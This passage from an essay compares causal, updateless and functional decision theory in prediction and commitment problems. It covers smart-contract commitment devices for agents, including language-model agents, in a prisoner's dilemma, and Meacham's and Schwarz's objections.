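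The situation is different if the submitted program still has to decide whether to cooperate. Suppose a company submits a language-model agent with no fixed instructions on this. The other side's contract runs a copy of the agent and repeats the copy's move. The real agent then deliberates, knowing that the other side's move is already fixed. If it follows causal decision theory, it defects. The copy does too, so the contract also defects. The company would have done better to submit a fixed rule or an agent that follows functional decision theory, and it could work this out by causal reasoning alone. Yudkowsky and Soares make the related criticism that, under causal decision theory, an agent should stop using the theory for future problems of this kind.

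An agent might also have a causal reason to cooperate if it cannot tell whether it is the copy. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* develops this argument for a predictor who simulates the agent. A simulated agent that takes one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real agent's box, while a real agent that takes one box gives up $1,000. With these sums, a probability of being the simulation above about 0.1% is enough to justify taking one box. The argument assumes that the simulation cares how much money the real agent gets and that the agent cannot recognise a simulation.

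### The price of a prediction and the price of a device

When a contract and a reliable prediction are both available, an agent can compare what they are worth. Suppose a counterpart in the prisoner's dilemma predicts the agent's move with accuracy *p* and then plays the move it predicted. As with the language models that predicted moves by reading programs, the agent expects 3*p* points if it cooperates and 5 − 4*p* if it defects. Cooperating therefore has the higher conditional payoff when *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

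A device that binds both players to cooperate gives the agent 3 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of the device. An agent that already cooperates expects 3*p* without a device, so it gains from one only if *c* is below 3(1 − *p*), and it gains less the better others can predict it. A causal reasoner knows before the prediction that without a device it will defect and can expect 5 − 4*p*, so it would pay up to 4*p* − 2. This is more than the cooperating agent would pay if *p* is above 5/7.

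| Accuracy of the prediction | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting | Most that an agent which would cooperate should pay | Most that a causal reasoner should pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **75%** | 2.25 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| **90%** | 2.70 | 1.40 | 0.30 | 1.60 |
| **99%** | 2.97 | 1.04 | 0.03 | 1.96 |

Three transactions at September 2026's median layer-2 fee would cost about 0.33 cents. If each point is worth $1, an agent that paid the whole fee and had no other costs would do better with the commitment device unless the prediction was more than about 99.9% accurate. On Ethereum itself, where three operations cost about 20.6 cents in April, prediction would be better above about 93% accuracy. Interest on a deposit and the risk of losing it wrongly would lower these thresholds. But prediction also requires the counterpart to obtain and run a copy of the agent, and the agent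 to let others see how it works.

The counterpart also has to agree to the contract, and it may prefer to rely on its prediction. When it wrongly predicts that a cooperative agent will defect, it defects and earns 5 points. At 90% accuracy, it averages 3.2 points against such an agent, more than the 3 it would get under the contract. The agent could compensate it, but the contract raises their combined payoff by only 0.1 points before costs. Against a causal reasoner that defects, the counterpart averages only 0.9 points without the contract, so it has good reason to sign.

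### Why causal decision theory rejects the comparison

The calculation that favours cooperating uses a different probability of the counterpart cooperating for each of the agent's moves. Causal decision theory requires the same probability for both once the counterpart has made its prediction. Let *q* be the probability that the counterpart has already settled on cooperating. The agent expects 3*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, from defecting. Defecting is worth 1 + *q* more, so it is the better choice for any value of *q*.

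*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* states a principle, Could-Have-Done-Better, that supports this reasoning. It rules out an act, such as taking one box in Newcomb's problem, if the agent knows the act will leave it worse off than some other act it can identify.

MacDermott and colleagues represent the disagreement with causal diagrams in which the agent's decision rule influences both its act and the prediction. Under functional decision theory, the agent imagines changing the rule, which alters both. Under causal decision theory, it imagines changing only the act, as if an outsider had imposed the change without the predictor's knowledge, so the prediction stays the same. An agent that signs before the prediction does not need to imagine anything different, because the signature is an ordinary cause of what the predictor does.

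### Acting as if one had committed

Yudkowsky and Soares support their decision theory by arguing that if it is rational to commit to an act in advance, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had committed to it. An agent that does this needs no contract, because it already follows the policy it would have bound itself to.

Some people sympathetic to functional decision theory recast it as a generalised precommitment. They say an agent should commit as early as it can to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. They need to claim only that it was rational to become an agent that pays the driver, not that paying is rational at the time. This version is meant to give the same recommendations as the original theory. But no deposit backs such a commitment, so others have to predict whether the agent will honour it.

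The generalised precommitment also needs an account of what a commitment can influence. MacDermott and colleagues show this by comparing causal and functional decision theory with an "updateless" version of causal decision theory, in which an agent picks the policy with the best causal effects and sticks to it whatever it later observes.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | With transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
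|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| **Updateless causal** | One box | One box | Defect |
| **Functional** | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The updateless version takes one box because the predictor responds to the agent's policy. It defects against a twin because changing one twin's policy has no physical effect on the other's. An agent that considered only which commitments it could usefully have made alone would therefore still defect. A contract binding both twins would secure cooperation, as would a commitment their developer made before copying them.

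An agent using functional decision theory cooperates with its twin because it treats the twin's policy as a logical consequence of its own. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how an agent could discover such logical effects by observation and experiment. The effects of a deposit are easier to estimate, because the agent can use evidence of how other parties have responded to deposits before.

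### Meacham's objection to relying on binding

According to Meacham, binding can mean either having an extra option that leads straight to the result of a chosen plan or having the willpower to carry out a plan later. A smart contract resembles the extra option, although it usually covers only part of a plan.

Meacham examines a proposal by the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who defend standard decision theory against cases in which it leads to disaster. In one case, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, each half the size of the one before. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Each piece seems worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she would accept a large but finite number. The three philosophers conclude that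 the disaster shows the value of binding, not a flaw in the theory. Meacham calls the underlying claim the Binding Principle: a bad result that only affects agents who cannot bind themselves does not count against a decision theory.

Meacham rejects this principle because adding an option to bind oneself changes the problem. Learning that it would have done well with a contract doesn't help an agent that has none. Other decision rules can also avoid some of these disasters without binding the agent. He describes a "cohesive" rule that tells an agent to act as it would have wanted to bind itself to act, given its original beliefs and values. Under this rule, Eve can stop after finitely many pieces.

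His objection is about how to judge a decision theory, and it is compatible with binding being useful to agents that can do it. A developer whose agents will always have access to suitable contracts could have them use causal decision theory and lose little. The objection matters more if the agents will also face counterparts who predict their behavior before the agents can sign a contract.

### Schwarz's objections to functional decision theory

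Schwarz doubts that agents should commit themselves in advance to taking one box in case they ever meet Newcomb's predictor. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a different predictor puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in this case, but agents disposed to take one box in the original problem get $1,000, while those disposed to take both get $1,001,000. An agent that doesn't know which predictor is more likely cannot tell which disposition will earn more. A commenter on his post replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while predictors like the one in Newcomb's Revenge are rare.

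Schwarz based *On Functional Decision Theory* on his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. His strongest example is a blackmailer who threatens to ruin someone unless they pay $1. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice "insane", since it is too late for the victim to avoid being blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

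He also questions the claim that agents following functional decision theory do better. Once blackmail has occurred, a causal reasoner loses $1, while an agent following functional decision theory is ruined. Agents known to refuse blackmail may still do better over a lifetime because they face fewer threats, but this depends on whom the agents meet. In another example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father followed functional decision theory when facing the same choice. The theory tells the man to have children, since he might not exist if it had recommended otherwise. A causal reasoner in his position would not have children and would have a better life.

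Schwarz also finds the theory incomplete. To compare two acts, an agent has to suppose that its decision procedure gives an output it mathematically cannot give. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement, so the supposition could support any conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they lack a satisfactory account of such reasoning. They regard the difficulty as technical, however, and note that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved statements that may be false.

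To build a successful agent, Schwarz would keep causal decision theory and change what the agent cares about. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that values the other player's points as much as its own gets 6 from cooperating with a cooperator and 5 from defecting. Against a defector, it gets 5 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it always cooperates. A contract that splits both players' rewards equally gives a selfish agent the same incentives without changing what it values. Against blackmail, Schwarz suggests giving the agent pride. An agent that would rather suffer than submit has a causal reason to refuse. Its pride deters only blackmailers who can detect it, but the agent does not have to reason about their predictions.
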